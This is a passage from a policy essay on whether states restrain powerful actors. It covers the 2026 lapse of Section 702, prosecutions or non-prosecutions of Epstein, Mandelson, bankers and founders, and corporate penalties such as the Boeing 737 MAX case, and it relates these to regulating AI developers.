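On 17 March 2026 the FISA court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year and, in the same ruling, found that the agencies had again broken the rules on searching. The opinion is still classified. The public knows about it only through newspaper reports based on leaks and through members of Congress who have read it but cannot repeat most of it.

According to the Brennan Center's summary of those reports, the FBI kept using a second, similar filtering tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and the NSA and CIA had similar tools. Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), relaying a New York Times report that cited one unnamed person, said the ruling barred the agencies from using such filters to pick out messages of particular people in contact with foreigners. Demand Progress (2026), a surveillance reform advocacy group, said the government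 had kept no audit trail for the searches, which, if true, means nobody can now check how agents used the tools.

In an April letter to other senators, Wyden (2026) wrote that the court had found "major compliance problems". In a letter of 3 June, he wrote that searches in the category that includes American politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025, and that the FBI had refused to explain why (Wyden, 2026). He treated this as clear evidence of abuse, but the increase alone does not prove it. Agents sometimes search for people to protect them, and the FBI classified at least 786 of its 2025 search terms as protective. An explanation from the FBI would have helped to show whether there was abuse.

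Members of both parties wanted the opinion published before they voted on renewal. In late April, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, wrote to the administration asking it to release the opinion within 15 days (quoted in Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The administration did not release it in that time. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Cotton had blocked Wyden's attempt to write a release requirement into law.

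RISAA already gives the government 180 days to review significant FISA court opinions for release, and the deadline for this opinion was 13 September. Baratta (2026) found in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that it was still secret almost two weeks later. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation by 6 November, according to VPNLab's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which relied on reporting by WIRED. On 24 November the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued to obtain the opinion.

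The two filtering tools and the missed deadline are the strongest recent evidence for the sceptics' first premise. Congress wrote specific limits into law in 2024. Within two years, the agencies had twice searched outside those limits, and the administration had missed the deadline for publishing the second ruling. The court caught the violations but renewed the programme both times.

### Section 702 lapses

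RISAA's two-year term was due to end on 20 April 2026. Congress first extended the law by ten days and then, at the end of April, until 12 June. The House passed a three-year renewal, but it stalled in the Senate. In early June a compromise with moderate reforms still looked possible, but then President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte was a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's opponents, and Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was in line for the job.

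On 11 June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 198 votes to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that seven Democrats voted in favour and 19 Republicans against, including Thomas Massie, who objected that the FBI could search for Americans without a warrant. Section 702 expired at the end of the next day, for the first time since its enactment in 2008. The law's own expiry clause automatically repealed it.

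The surveillance continued because, according to the Congressional Research Service, a clause in the 2008 law keeps existing orders and directives in force. The FISA court's 17 March approval therefore covers the collection into March 2027.

Some members of Congress doubted that this would hold. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that no court had tested the theory, and the committee's Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, worried that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. However, the law extends that protection to existing directives, and Himes was right only in a narrow sense. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) notes that the FISA court ruled on a similar clause in 2008, after Yahoo had refused a directive and the law behind it expired. The court held that the directive was still binding,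 and Congress later made the wording clearer.

The urgency to renew the surveillance authority disappeared once it was clear that collection had not stopped. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that talks had stalled and that Trump would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

After Democrats won control of both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections, supporters of Section 702 planned to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new members arrived, according to Baratta (2026) in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Himes argued for acting quickly because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waited until the next year. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so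 close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. On 4 December, anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) still described the law as lapsed.

### Was the lapse a form of restraint?

Congress repealed a surveillance law, but the surveillance has so far continued unchanged. The agencies are not defying the repeal, because Congress wrote a clause that lets existing orders continue. If Congress does nothing before the court's approval runs out in March 2027, the government will generally have to return to FISA's ordinary rules, which require a separate court order for each target. It could not get orders for anywhere near 350,000 targets.

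The case for calling the lapse a restraint also has a weakness, because Congress did not set out to end the programme. Most of those who voted no were Democrats, and their leaders objected above all to Pulte. Even so, they withheld a power the government says contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefings, because they did not trust the people who would use it. That fits the idea of a legislature restraining an executive fairly well, and the sceptics' argument hardly accounts for it.

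It is unclear whether this restraint will last. Six days before the lapse, Cotton and Senator Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to authorise surveillance that the law would no longer cover. If a president did that after March 2027, the lapse would strongly support the sceptics' case.

### Leaks, delay and expiry dates

Secrecy explains much of the delay in this record. The telephone programme ran under court orders for seven years before Snowden exposed it, and two more years passed before an appeals court ruled it illegal. News of the FISA court's March 2026 findings also first came from leaks. The filtering tool discovered in 2024 is a partial exception, because the government's own overseers found it and the court's opinion became public in September 2025. This shows that internal oversight can work, but the public learned of the violation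 more than a year after the overseers did.

Expiry dates have done more than lawsuits to force changes, because they require supporters of surveillance, rather than reformers, to win a majority. In 2024, reformers needed a majority to add a warrant requirement and were defeated by a tie. When supporters of surveillance needed the majority in June 2026, they lost by 20 votes. The approaching expiry of Section 215 put the same pressure on Congress in 2015.

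The government has found a way to weaken the effect of the law's expiry date. It renewed its court approval in March 2026, a month before the law was first due to expire, so that collection could continue for most of a year after the law lapsed. It had done much the same in 2024, when the ACLU accused the Biden administration of using a secret court to get round Congress. An expiry date would constrain the government more if approvals ended with the law, although legislators might then be more afraid to let it lapse.

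An expiry date on a surveillance power helps those who want limits, because the government has to get the power renewed. An expiry date on a law restricting AI developers would have the opposite effect, because supporters of regulation would have to get it renewed, and a company that disliked the law could wait for it to expire.

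## Whether powerful individuals escape prosecution

The sceptics' second premise is that powerful people and firms seldom face punishment. For individuals, this is partly right. James Clapper gave Congress a false answer about surveillance and was never charged. The financier Jeffrey Epstein avoided serious federal charges for more than a decade, and American prosecutors bring less than half as many white-collar cases as they did in 2011. But courts have also convicted famous founders and former presidents, usually after they had lost whatever was protecting them.

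### Impunity, leniency and selective enforcement

Impunity means the state does not punish someone for a crime it could prove they committed. Leniency means the state punishes someone less severely than it usually does for the same conduct. Selective enforcement means officials choose whom to pursue for reasons unrelated to the offence, such as wealth or party. A president who had prosecutors charge critics and spare donors would be enforcing the law selectively even if every critic was guilty.

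Hardly any government has the data needed to distinguish selective enforcement from leniency or weak cases. Researchers would need to know how many offences occurred, including unreported ones, and how strong the evidence was against each suspect, so that they could compare powerful suspects with ordinary ones. If prosecutors dropped strong cases against the powerful but charged other people on similar evidence, selective enforcement would be producing impunity. If they charged both groups but the powerful got shorter sentences, that would be leniency. If the cases against the powerful were weaker, perhaps because lawyers had approved every step, the problem would be the state's lack of power to prosecute them, not its unwillingness.

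### The fall in white-collar prosecutions

The best American figures come from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research project founded at Syracuse University that obtains case records under freedom-of-information law. TRAC's *Federal Prosecution of White-Collar Crimes Receiving Less and Less Attention* (2025) counts the federal prosecutions that the Justice Department classifies as white-collar, most of them for fraud. The total peaked at 10,909 in fiscal 1995 and again at 10,162 in fiscal 2011. It then fell under presidents of both parties, to 4,332 in fiscal 2024.

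*The white-collar defence lawyers with nothing to do* (Wiggins and Palma, 2026) reported that the total for 2025 was the lowest since at least 1986. The Economist's *There's never been a better time to commit financial fraud* (2026) reported 2,008 cases in the six months to March 2026. At that pace, the fiscal year would have slightly more than 4,000 cases, half the number of 20 years earlier. That could mean the fall has levelled off, but TRAC's *White Collar Crime Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026), which has later monthly figures, found filings running 18 percent below the previous year.

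The Justice Department nevertheless described 2025 as "record-setting" for its Fraud Section. The department's *Criminal Division's Fraud Section Announces Historic Year of Accomplishments* (2026) reports that the section charged more than 260 defendants and indicted three companies, its first corporate indictments in over 15 years. The section also took part in the department's largest ever health care fraud operation, which targeted alleged schemes to obtain more than $14.6 billion.

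Both accounts can be true. The Fraud Section has a little over 200 lawyers, whereas TRAC counts cases from federal prosecutors across the country, and 260 defendants would be about 7 percent of the total that TRAC projected for fiscal 2025. The section's record highs are also for the size of the alleged frauds and the number of companies indicted. A few very large cases can set a record for the amount of alleged fraud even as the number of people prosecuted keeps falling.

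The department also said that it had charged slightly more people with fraud in 2025 than in the last year of the Biden administration (ProPublica, 2026), which is harder to reconcile with TRAC's figures. Some of the difference may come from labelling, because TRAC relies on the category that prosecutors give each case and has complained that the department withheld some of those categories.

Wiggins (2026) reported in *US Department of Justice loses a quarter of its lawyers* that total federal prosecutions rose 5.5 percent in 2025, to 85,645, and that more than half concerned immigration. The fall in white-collar cases therefore looks at least partly like a choice about the department's priorities.

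Closed cases give a better view of those choices. ProPublica found that the Justice Department closed more than 23,000 criminal cases without charges in the first six months of the second Trump administration. It closed nearly 11,000 of them in February 2025, when officials ordered prosecutors to review every case opened before October 2022. The department called this a clean-up of its data. That may be true of cases that had been inactive for years, but it is less convincing for the 25 foreign bribery cases the department closed, more than the previous three new administrations combined closed in their first six months. President Trump had ordered a pause in new investigations under the foreign bribery law that February.

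Prosecutors record a reason when they close a case, and these reasons are the closest thing to data for distinguishing impunity from weak evidence. They dropped one of the bribery cases, involving a large carmaker that had itself reported possible violations, citing the "prioritization of federal resources and interests", which suggests a lack of will. In New Jersey, they recorded insufficient evidence as the reason for closing a batch of union corruption cases, which would normally suggest that the evidence was weak. But the retired prosecutor who had opened most of those cases was disturbed to hear that his old office was closing them, so the recorded reasons may not always be reliable.

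Case counts cannot show how many crimes went unpunished, because a fall might mean less crime, fewer referrals from investigators, or less effort by prosecutors. TRAC has some evidence of less effort. Prosecutors filed charges in 24 percent of the white-collar cases referred to them in the first half of fiscal 2025, compared with the normal 30 to 50 percent. Referrals also leave out crimes that nobody noticed. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of fraud at large American public companies is ever detected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had reason to look harder. The economists compared the fraud that was then found at those clients with the fraud found at other companies.

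The counts are also a poor measure of how powerful the defendants were. The white-collar category includes identity theft and small benefit frauds, and only 44 of the 4,332 prosecutions in fiscal 2024 involved a charge against a corporation. If prosecutors dropped a thousand identity-theft cases to pursue one bank chairman, the total would fall sharply even though they had become tougher on the powerful.

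### Jeffrey Epstein

The Epstein case is unusually useful because the public knows a good deal about the evidence prosecutors had and what they decided to do with it. Police in Palm Beach, Florida, began investigating Epstein in 2005 after a parent reported that he had molested a 14-year-old girl. By May 2007 a federal prosecutor had drafted a 60-count indictment.

Epstein never faced that indictment. In September 2007 the US attorney in Miami, Alexander Acosta, approved a non-prosecution agreement under which federal prosecutors would drop the case if Epstein pleaded guilty to two state prostitution offences. He did so in June 2008 and served about 13 months in a county jail, which he could leave for work up to 12 hours a day, six days a week. The agreement also promised that the office would not charge his "potential co-conspirators". Prosecutors kept the agreement from his victims until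 it was too late to object.

Epstein was treated leniently but did go to jail, while anyone who had helped him came closer to impunity. It is less clear that his status was the reason. The Justice Department's ethics office concluded in 2020 that Acosta had shown poor judgment, but it found no evidence that corruption or Epstein's wealth had swayed him. That finding deserves some weight, although the department was judging itself. Wealthy defendants can also influence prosecutors legally. Epstein's lawyers, including Kenneth Starr, who had led the investigation of President Clinton, took their objections to senior officials in Washington.

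In November 2018 the Miami Herald published a long investigation of the agreement that included interviews with victims. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Epstein with sex trafficking of minors the following July, arguing that the agreement bound only the Florida office. He killed himself in jail a month later. In December 2021 a jury convicted his associate Ghislaine Maxwell of helping him abuse girls, and she received 20 years in prison. The Supreme Court declined in October 2025 to hear her argument that the Florida agreement protected her too.

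The Manhattan charges concerned conduct between 2002 and 2005, so the state already had a serious case in 2007 and the legal means to bring it. The delay therefore reflects unwillingness to prosecute much more than a lack of power.

Prosecutors have not pursued many more of Epstein's contacts. In July 2025 the Justice Department and the FBI announced that they had found no evidence that would justify investigating anyone they had not already charged. Four months later President Trump asked for an investigation of Epstein's links with several prominent Democrats and JPMorgan Chase, and Attorney General Pam Bondi assigned a prosecutor the same day. If Trump chose the names because of party, that was selective enforcement, regardless of what the prosecutor later found.

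Congress passed the Epstein Files Transparency Act that November with one vote against it in the House. The law gave the department 30 days to publish its files, but the department released most of them six weeks late, at the end of January 2026. According to JURIST's *Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor arrested for misconduct in office following Epstein disclosures*, the release contained more than 3 million pages, along with 180,000 pictures and 2,000 videos.

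In the United States, people named in the Epstein files faced consequences mostly from employers. Former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers went on leave from Harvard, and Brad Karp resigned as chair of the law firm Paul Weiss (Lawless, 2026, *Europe reels at Epstein files, sacking top diplomats, politicians, even princes*). In Europe, officials lost their posts in several countries, and Norway's economic crimes unit opened a corruption investigation into a former prime minister, Thorbjørn Jagland. This contrast reflects differences in politics more than in criminal justice. Friendship with Epstein was not a crime, and appearing in the files does not prove one, so the shortage of American prosecutions does not by itself show that powerful people escape prosecution.

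### The arrests in Britain

On 19 February 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the king's brother and former Prince Andrew, on suspicion of misconduct in public office, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. He allegedly sent Epstein confidential trade reports while he was Britain's trade envoy, between 2001 and 2011. JURIST reported that the investigation did not directly concern any sexual offence. Police released him under investigation after about 11 hours, meaning they had neither charged nor exonerated him (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

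At the time, Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor had denied wrongdoing over his ties to Epstein but had not answered the new allegations (DW, 2026). By October, he was denying all wrongdoing, according to *Why is Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor suing the police?* (Barker, 2026).

Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor sued over the searches of two properties linked to him. The police had applied for warrants under sections 8 and 9 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, and a judge decided that section 8 was enough. Gill (2026), in *Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor Wins High Court Challenge as Police Search Warrants Ruled Unlawful*, explains that both sides later agreed that the warrants should have rested on section 9, which has extra safeguards for confidential material. The High Court quashed the warrants on 22 July, and the public found out on 8 October.

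Andrew objects to the police keeping some of what they seized, and a court will not settle the dispute until 2027. Law360's *Probe Into Andrew Continues After Search Warrants Quashed* reported that the judge said the criminal investigation could continue. The ruling that quashed the warrants could still weaken the case if the police have to return important documents. It is poor evidence of special treatment because the safeguards cover anyone's confidential papers, though few suspects can afford to enforce them in the High Court.

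The Metropolitan Police arrested Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister and ambassador to Washington, four days after Mountbatten-Windsor's arrest and on suspicion of the same offence. He allegedly passed confidential government information to Epstein. His lawyers said after the arrest that he was cooperating and wanted to clear his name. *Plaid Cymru hits out as No 10 abandons plans to strip Mandelson* (Mansfield, 2026) still described the claims as allegations at the end of November, and prosecutors had announced no charge against either man by early December.

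The case against Mandelson may depend on American officials. In August, *Peter Mandelson investigation 'on brink of collapse'* (Burford, 2026) relayed a Daily Telegraph report that the Justice Department and the FBI had ignored British requests for unredacted Epstein files. If so, British police could lack the evidence to pursue a powerful suspect even if they were willing to.

Political penalties have also been uneven. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, dismissed Mandelson as ambassador in September 2025 and later promised a law to remove his peerage. Starmer's successor's government has shelved the plan for now. A spokesperson said ministers would still legislate but gave no date, according to Inquisitr's *No 10 shelves law to strip Mandelson's peerage over Epstein ties* (2026).

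Parliament was more successful at obtaining documents. In February the House of Commons demanded the papers on Mandelson's appointment, and the government was still publishing them in November. Alencar (2026) reported in *New Mandelson files to be released 'by Christmas'* that the police had cleared further files for release that month. Later in November, the Cabinet Office published the third volume of its *Return to an Address of the Honourable the House of Commons* (2026).

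Britain has so far shown only that it will arrest very prominent people, not that it will punish them. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Lawless that parliamentary government helps accountability because a prime minister needs Parliament's confidence to stay in office. That may explain why Mandelson fell so quickly. But the British arrests followed disclosures that an American law had forced, so both countries contributed.

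### Bankers after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is probably the sceptics' best case. After hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, prosecutors sent more than 800 bank officials to prison. After 2008, Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse became known as the only senior Wall Street banker to go to prison over the crisis. He received 30 months in 2013 for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. Prosecutors convicted dozens of other bankers, but mostly from small institutions.

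Prosecutions were scarce partly because fraud was hard to prove. Selling bad mortgages is a crime only if the seller deceives somebody on purpose, and top executives were often not directly involved in the sales and had lawyers who had approved the disclosures. In 2009 a Brooklyn jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers, Ralph Cioffi and Matthew Tannin, although prosecutors had emails in which the two men worried about the funds they were recommending to investors.

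In a 2014 essay, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, doubted the department's excuses for charging so few bankers, though he had no opinion on whether any particular banker was guilty. He blamed the transfer of FBI agents to counterterrorism, prosecutors' preference for easier insider-trading cases, and a habit of settling with companies instead of building cases against the people who ran them.

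Iceland, by contrast, created a special prosecutor's office in late 2008, and its courts convicted more than 20 bankers and businessmen, including the former chief executive of Kaupthing, the country's largest bank. These cases suggest that American prosecutors could have tried harder, but the comparison is imperfect because Iceland's big banks had already collapsed and a trial could no longer endanger them.

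### Convicted founders and heads of government

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had friends in politics and gave tens of millions of dollars to American political campaigns. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after spending customers' deposits, and prosecutors charged him a month later. Three close colleagues pleaded guilty and testified against him, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

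Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which falsely claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Her board included two former secretaries of state. In January 2022 a jury convicted her on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on four counts that concerned patients. A judge sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison.

Some powerful people are convicted and then pardoned. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned Trevor Milton, founder of the truck company Nikola, whom a jury had convicted of defrauding investors. Milton and his wife had given more than $1.8 million to Trump's re-election effort. Trump said prosecutors had gone after Milton for supporting him. In October 2025 Trump also pardoned Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme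 and served four months in prison.

Several countries have convicted former heads of government in the past two years. Brazil's Supreme Court sentenced Jair Bolsonaro to 27 years in September 2025 for plotting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. The United States had imposed a 50 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly in protest at the trial, but the court continued. The case is rare evidence of a state enforcing its law against a powerful man at considerable economic cost. In February 2026, a trial court in Seoul sentenced Yoon Suk Yeol, South Korea's former president, to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection when he declared martial law.

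The case of Malaysia's former prime minister Najib Razak comes close to a natural experiment, because much of the evidence against him existed before control of the prosecutors changed. In 2015, while investigators were looking into hundreds of millions of dollars in his bank accounts, he replaced the attorney general. The new attorney general cleared him in January 2016, accepting that the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family. Najib lost the election of May 2018, and prosecutors charged him within two months. He went to prison in 2022, and in December 2025 a court convicted him again over the looting of 1MDB, a state investment fund.

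The Justice Department dropped its two criminal cases against Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election, because its policy forbids prosecuting a sitting president.

Convicting a former leader can also reflect selective enforcement. In November 2025 a tribunal in Bangladesh sentenced Sheikh Hasina to death in her absence for the killing of protesters. Her own government had set up the tribunal, which had earlier condemned several of her opponents. Human rights groups criticised the fairness of her trial. A sceptic could reasonably argue that such cases show only that new rulers punish their predecessors.

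### What the convicted had in common

These cases can't show how often powerful people escape prosecution, because those who escape are never tried and the famous cases drew attention for being unusual. People also judge how powerful someone was after they know the outcome. Bankman-Fried looked very powerful in October 2022 and weak by December, so anyone who classes him as an ordinary fraudster rather than a powerful person is relying on his later conviction. Features shared by the convicted are informative only when compared with those of people who escaped.

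The clearest pattern in these cases is that powerful people were prosecuted after they lost what had protected them. Najib had lost office and Bankman-Fried had lost his money before prosecutors charged them. Yoon is a partial exception, because investigators arrested him while he was suspended but still formally president.

Powerful people seem more likely to be prosecuted when their victims are rich. Holmes's investors included the families of Rupert Murdoch and Betsy DeVos, whereas many of Epstein's victims in Florida were girls from poor families. But rich victims were not enough to get most senior bankers prosecuted after 2008, even though large investors had lost heavily on mortgage bonds. Prosecutors also needed documents or insiders to prove deliberate deceit. They had such evidence against Holmes and Bankman-Fried, but not against most senior bankers.

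Independent prosecutors also matter. Epstein's case was revived by a different office from the one that made the agreement, and Iceland and South Korea both appointed special prosecutors.

The leaders of AI companies resemble these people in some respects. They make large claims to wealthy investors, and their companies keep extensive electronic records. If one of them lied about a product and investors lost billions, that leader could well be prosecuted as Holmes was. For now, though, their investors have mostly done well and their governments want their products, so their position is closer to that of bankers in 2007 than to Bankman-Fried's after his exchange failed.

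Prosecuting executives for endangering the public is harder than prosecuting them over investors' losses. Skipping a safety test is generally not a crime, and an executive who released a dangerous model could argue that experts disagreed about the risk. The case of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, is limited evidence of this difficulty. She went to prison for deceiving investors, but the charges about patients failed.

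The timing of these punishments is also a problem for regulation. Courts usually punished powerful people after their companies had collapsed or they had left office. Late punishment can still deter others and compensate some victims, but a rule against releasing a dangerous model has to work while the developer is at its most successful.

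## Whether penalties restrain large companies

Rules on frontier AI developers would mostly apply to companies. A company cannot go to prison, and the largest ones can pay almost any fine a court is likely to impose. Fines and criminal settlements have a poor record of changing how such companies behave, though orders that keep a product off the market have worked better.

### When a fine deters

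The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated both the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as things the public can choose, partly through what it spends on police and courts. For a company that weighs only money, this reasoning gives a simple condition. The company obeys a rule when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the state catches and penalises it, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule.

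Suppose an AI developer can earn an extra $300 million by skipping a month of safety tests and releasing a model early. If the fine is $1 billion and the chance of paying it is 20 percent, the expected penalty is $200 million. That is less than the gain, so the developer skips the tests. To deter it, the state could raise the fine above $1.5 billion or the chance of a penalty above 30 percent. Delay makes deterrence harder. If the developer pays five years later and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $1 billion fine costs it about $620 million today, and the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 48 percent.

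Raising fines costs a government less than hiring inspectors. But larger fines deter companies only up to a point, because judges hesitate to impose ruinous ones and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The formula also treats the company as a single person. In practice shareholders pay the fine, while the managers who broke the rule may have collected their bonuses and left. If managers can be prosecuted, they have penalties of their own to consider. Losing a licence can cost a company far more than a fine, and customers may punish it by going elsewhere. An order to stop takes away the gain from breaking the rule, whereas a company can weigh the other penalties against that gain.

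### Settling with companies

American prosecutors often settle with large companies through a deferred prosecution agreement. They file a charge but suspend it while the company pays, cooperates and promises to reform. If the company keeps its promises, they drop the charge after a few years. In a non-prosecution agreement, they agree not to pursue a charge. In a radio report, Zarroli traced the idea to deals for first-time shoplifters and drug users.

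Brandon Garrett, a law professor then at the University of Virginia, found more than 300 such agreements with companies in about a decade. The University of Virginia's *Law Professor's Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations* reports that the largest public companies received a disproportionate share of them and that prosecutors charged no employees in two-thirds of the cases. In *Too Big to Jail*, Garrett also found that many companies paid no criminal fine and that the promised reforms were usually vague.

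These findings fit the sceptics' argument, but they don't show that prosecutors could have done better. Garrett accepted that an agreement may be the only way to get any result against a company ready to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers. In that case, prosecutors would be settling as much because they lack power as because they lack will.

Prosecutors also settle because they fear that a conviction would hurt people who did nothing wrong. The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment and conviction in 2002, and its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. Ten years later HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, admitted that weak controls had let Mexican drug traffickers launder money through it. It paid $1.9 billion, about five weeks of that year's pre-tax profit, under a deferred prosecution agreement. Republican congressional staff reported in 2016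 that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, after British officials warned of the danger to the financial system.

Criminal convictions may have been less dangerous to large companies than officials thought. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas both pleaded guilty to American charges in 2014 and stayed in business because regulators let them keep their licences. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff found no publicly traded company that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. This suggests that convictions rarely destroy such companies, although prosecutors may have spared the ones most likely to fail.

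### The criminal case against Boeing

Boeing's case is a good test of the government's willingness to penalize a large company, because Boeing signed a confession and the government then spent more than four years deciding how to act on it.

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing employees deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the software, and the agency set pilots' training requirements using incomplete information. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

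On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Most of the $2.5 billion Boeing agreed to pay was compensation, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Levin (2021) reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* that Boeing had already set the airlines' money aside. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, or about 0.4 percent of Boeing's 2020 revenue. JD Supra, a legal news site, noted that the penalty was at the low end of the sentencing guidelines range. Prosecutors blamed particular employees rather than the whole company, which is why, according to PubK Group, they did not require an independent monitor.

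The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) later put Boeing's gain from the fraud at $243.6 million, the same sum as the penalty. By Becker's reasoning, a penalty equal to the gain would not, alone, have deterred even a company that was certain to be caught. On this calculation the legal maximum was twice the gain, which would deter only if the chance of a penalty were above one half. If the state catches only a third of large-company fraud, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated, the fine has to exceed three times the gain to deter it.

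With the compensation included, Boeing paid about ten times its gain, although it would have owed the airlines much of that money anyway. Prosecutors based the fine on Boeing's gain, but the law also allows a fine of twice the victims' losses, and lawyers for the families used that rule to ask for up to $24.8 billion.

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with the Department of Justice ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That May the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement. The department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives its reasons. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing's own assessments had warned that doing assembly steps out of order could produce planes unfit to fly. Senior executives still prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over fixing the problem, and the staff responsible for preventing fraud took no part in the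 assessments.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and serve three years' probation under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal that December. In his *Order* (2024), he objected to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor and said the deal sidelined the court. Boeing could have vetoed one of the government's six candidates for monitor, and ignoring the monitor's advice would not have violated its probation.

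O'Connor had wanted stronger supervision, but the next deal was weaker. In May 2025, less than a month before the trial was due, the department agreed to drop the charge. Boeing would pay the same additional fine and give the families another $444.5 million, but it would not plead guilty. It would also choose a consultant to replace the monitor. The department promised that, as long as Boeing kept to the agreement, it would not prosecute the company for the fraud even if the judge refused to dismiss the charge.

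Prosecutors said that a trial was risky because a jury had acquitted a Boeing pilot over the same events. O'Connor's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) called this argument "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief lawyer had signed an admission covering every element of the crime. O'Connor agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not provide the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But he dismissed the case, since binding precedent does not let a judge refuse a dismissal merely because he thinks it is against the public interest.

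The families appealed and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal, and that it was too late to challenge the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had ended it. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the families, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026, according to the Department of Justice's case timeline, *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

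This is close to the pattern the sceptics predict. The government had a confession and a trial date and gave up both. Fortune (2025) cited experts who said a conviction could have endangered Boeing's position as a federal contractor, and two months before the deal the Air Force had chosen Boeing to build its next fighter jet. There is no public evidence that this influenced the prosecutors. They also argued that the agreement paid the families sooner and with certainty, an argument O'Connor did not dismiss as easily. Some of the families supported the agreement.

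### What the FAA did to Boeing

The FAA was much tougher on Boeing than the prosecutors were. It grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash, and Levin reported that halted deliveries and cancelled orders cost the company billions. According to FlightGlobal (2025), the agency also took away Boeing's authority in 2019 to certify individual 737 MAX jets as fit to fly, and waited until September 2025 to give part of it back.

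After the panel blew out in January 2024, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 of the jets a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after inspecting the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). By May 2026 Boeing had passed another FAA review and was preparing to build 47 a month, according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026).

The agency also sought a $3.1 million fine for safety violations around the time of the blowout, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. By comparison, the difference between 38 and 47 jets a month is worth about $450 million in monthly sales, at around $50 million a jet, although much less in profit. The limit cost Boeing little at first, because a strike and its own production problems kept output below 38 for most of 2024. Once the factory recovered, Boeing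 could not exceed 38 without satisfying the inspectors.

Customers restrained Boeing less. Fortune (2024) reported that airlines ordered about 750 of the jets in 2021, 700 in 2022 and nearly 1,000 in 2023. Airbus is the only other large maker of such planes and had a waiting list of several years, so an airline that distrusted Boeing had few alternatives. Buyers of the most capable AI models also have only a few suppliers.

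The FAA had advantages that prosecutors lacked. Boeing needed the agency's permission to sell each plane, so the agency did not have to prove a crime to a jury. It could also ease the limits step by step, whereas prosecutors feared that a conviction might do lasting damage. But the FAA was late to ground the plane, acting only after both crashes and after China and the European Union had grounded it in March 2019.

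### Fines on technology companies

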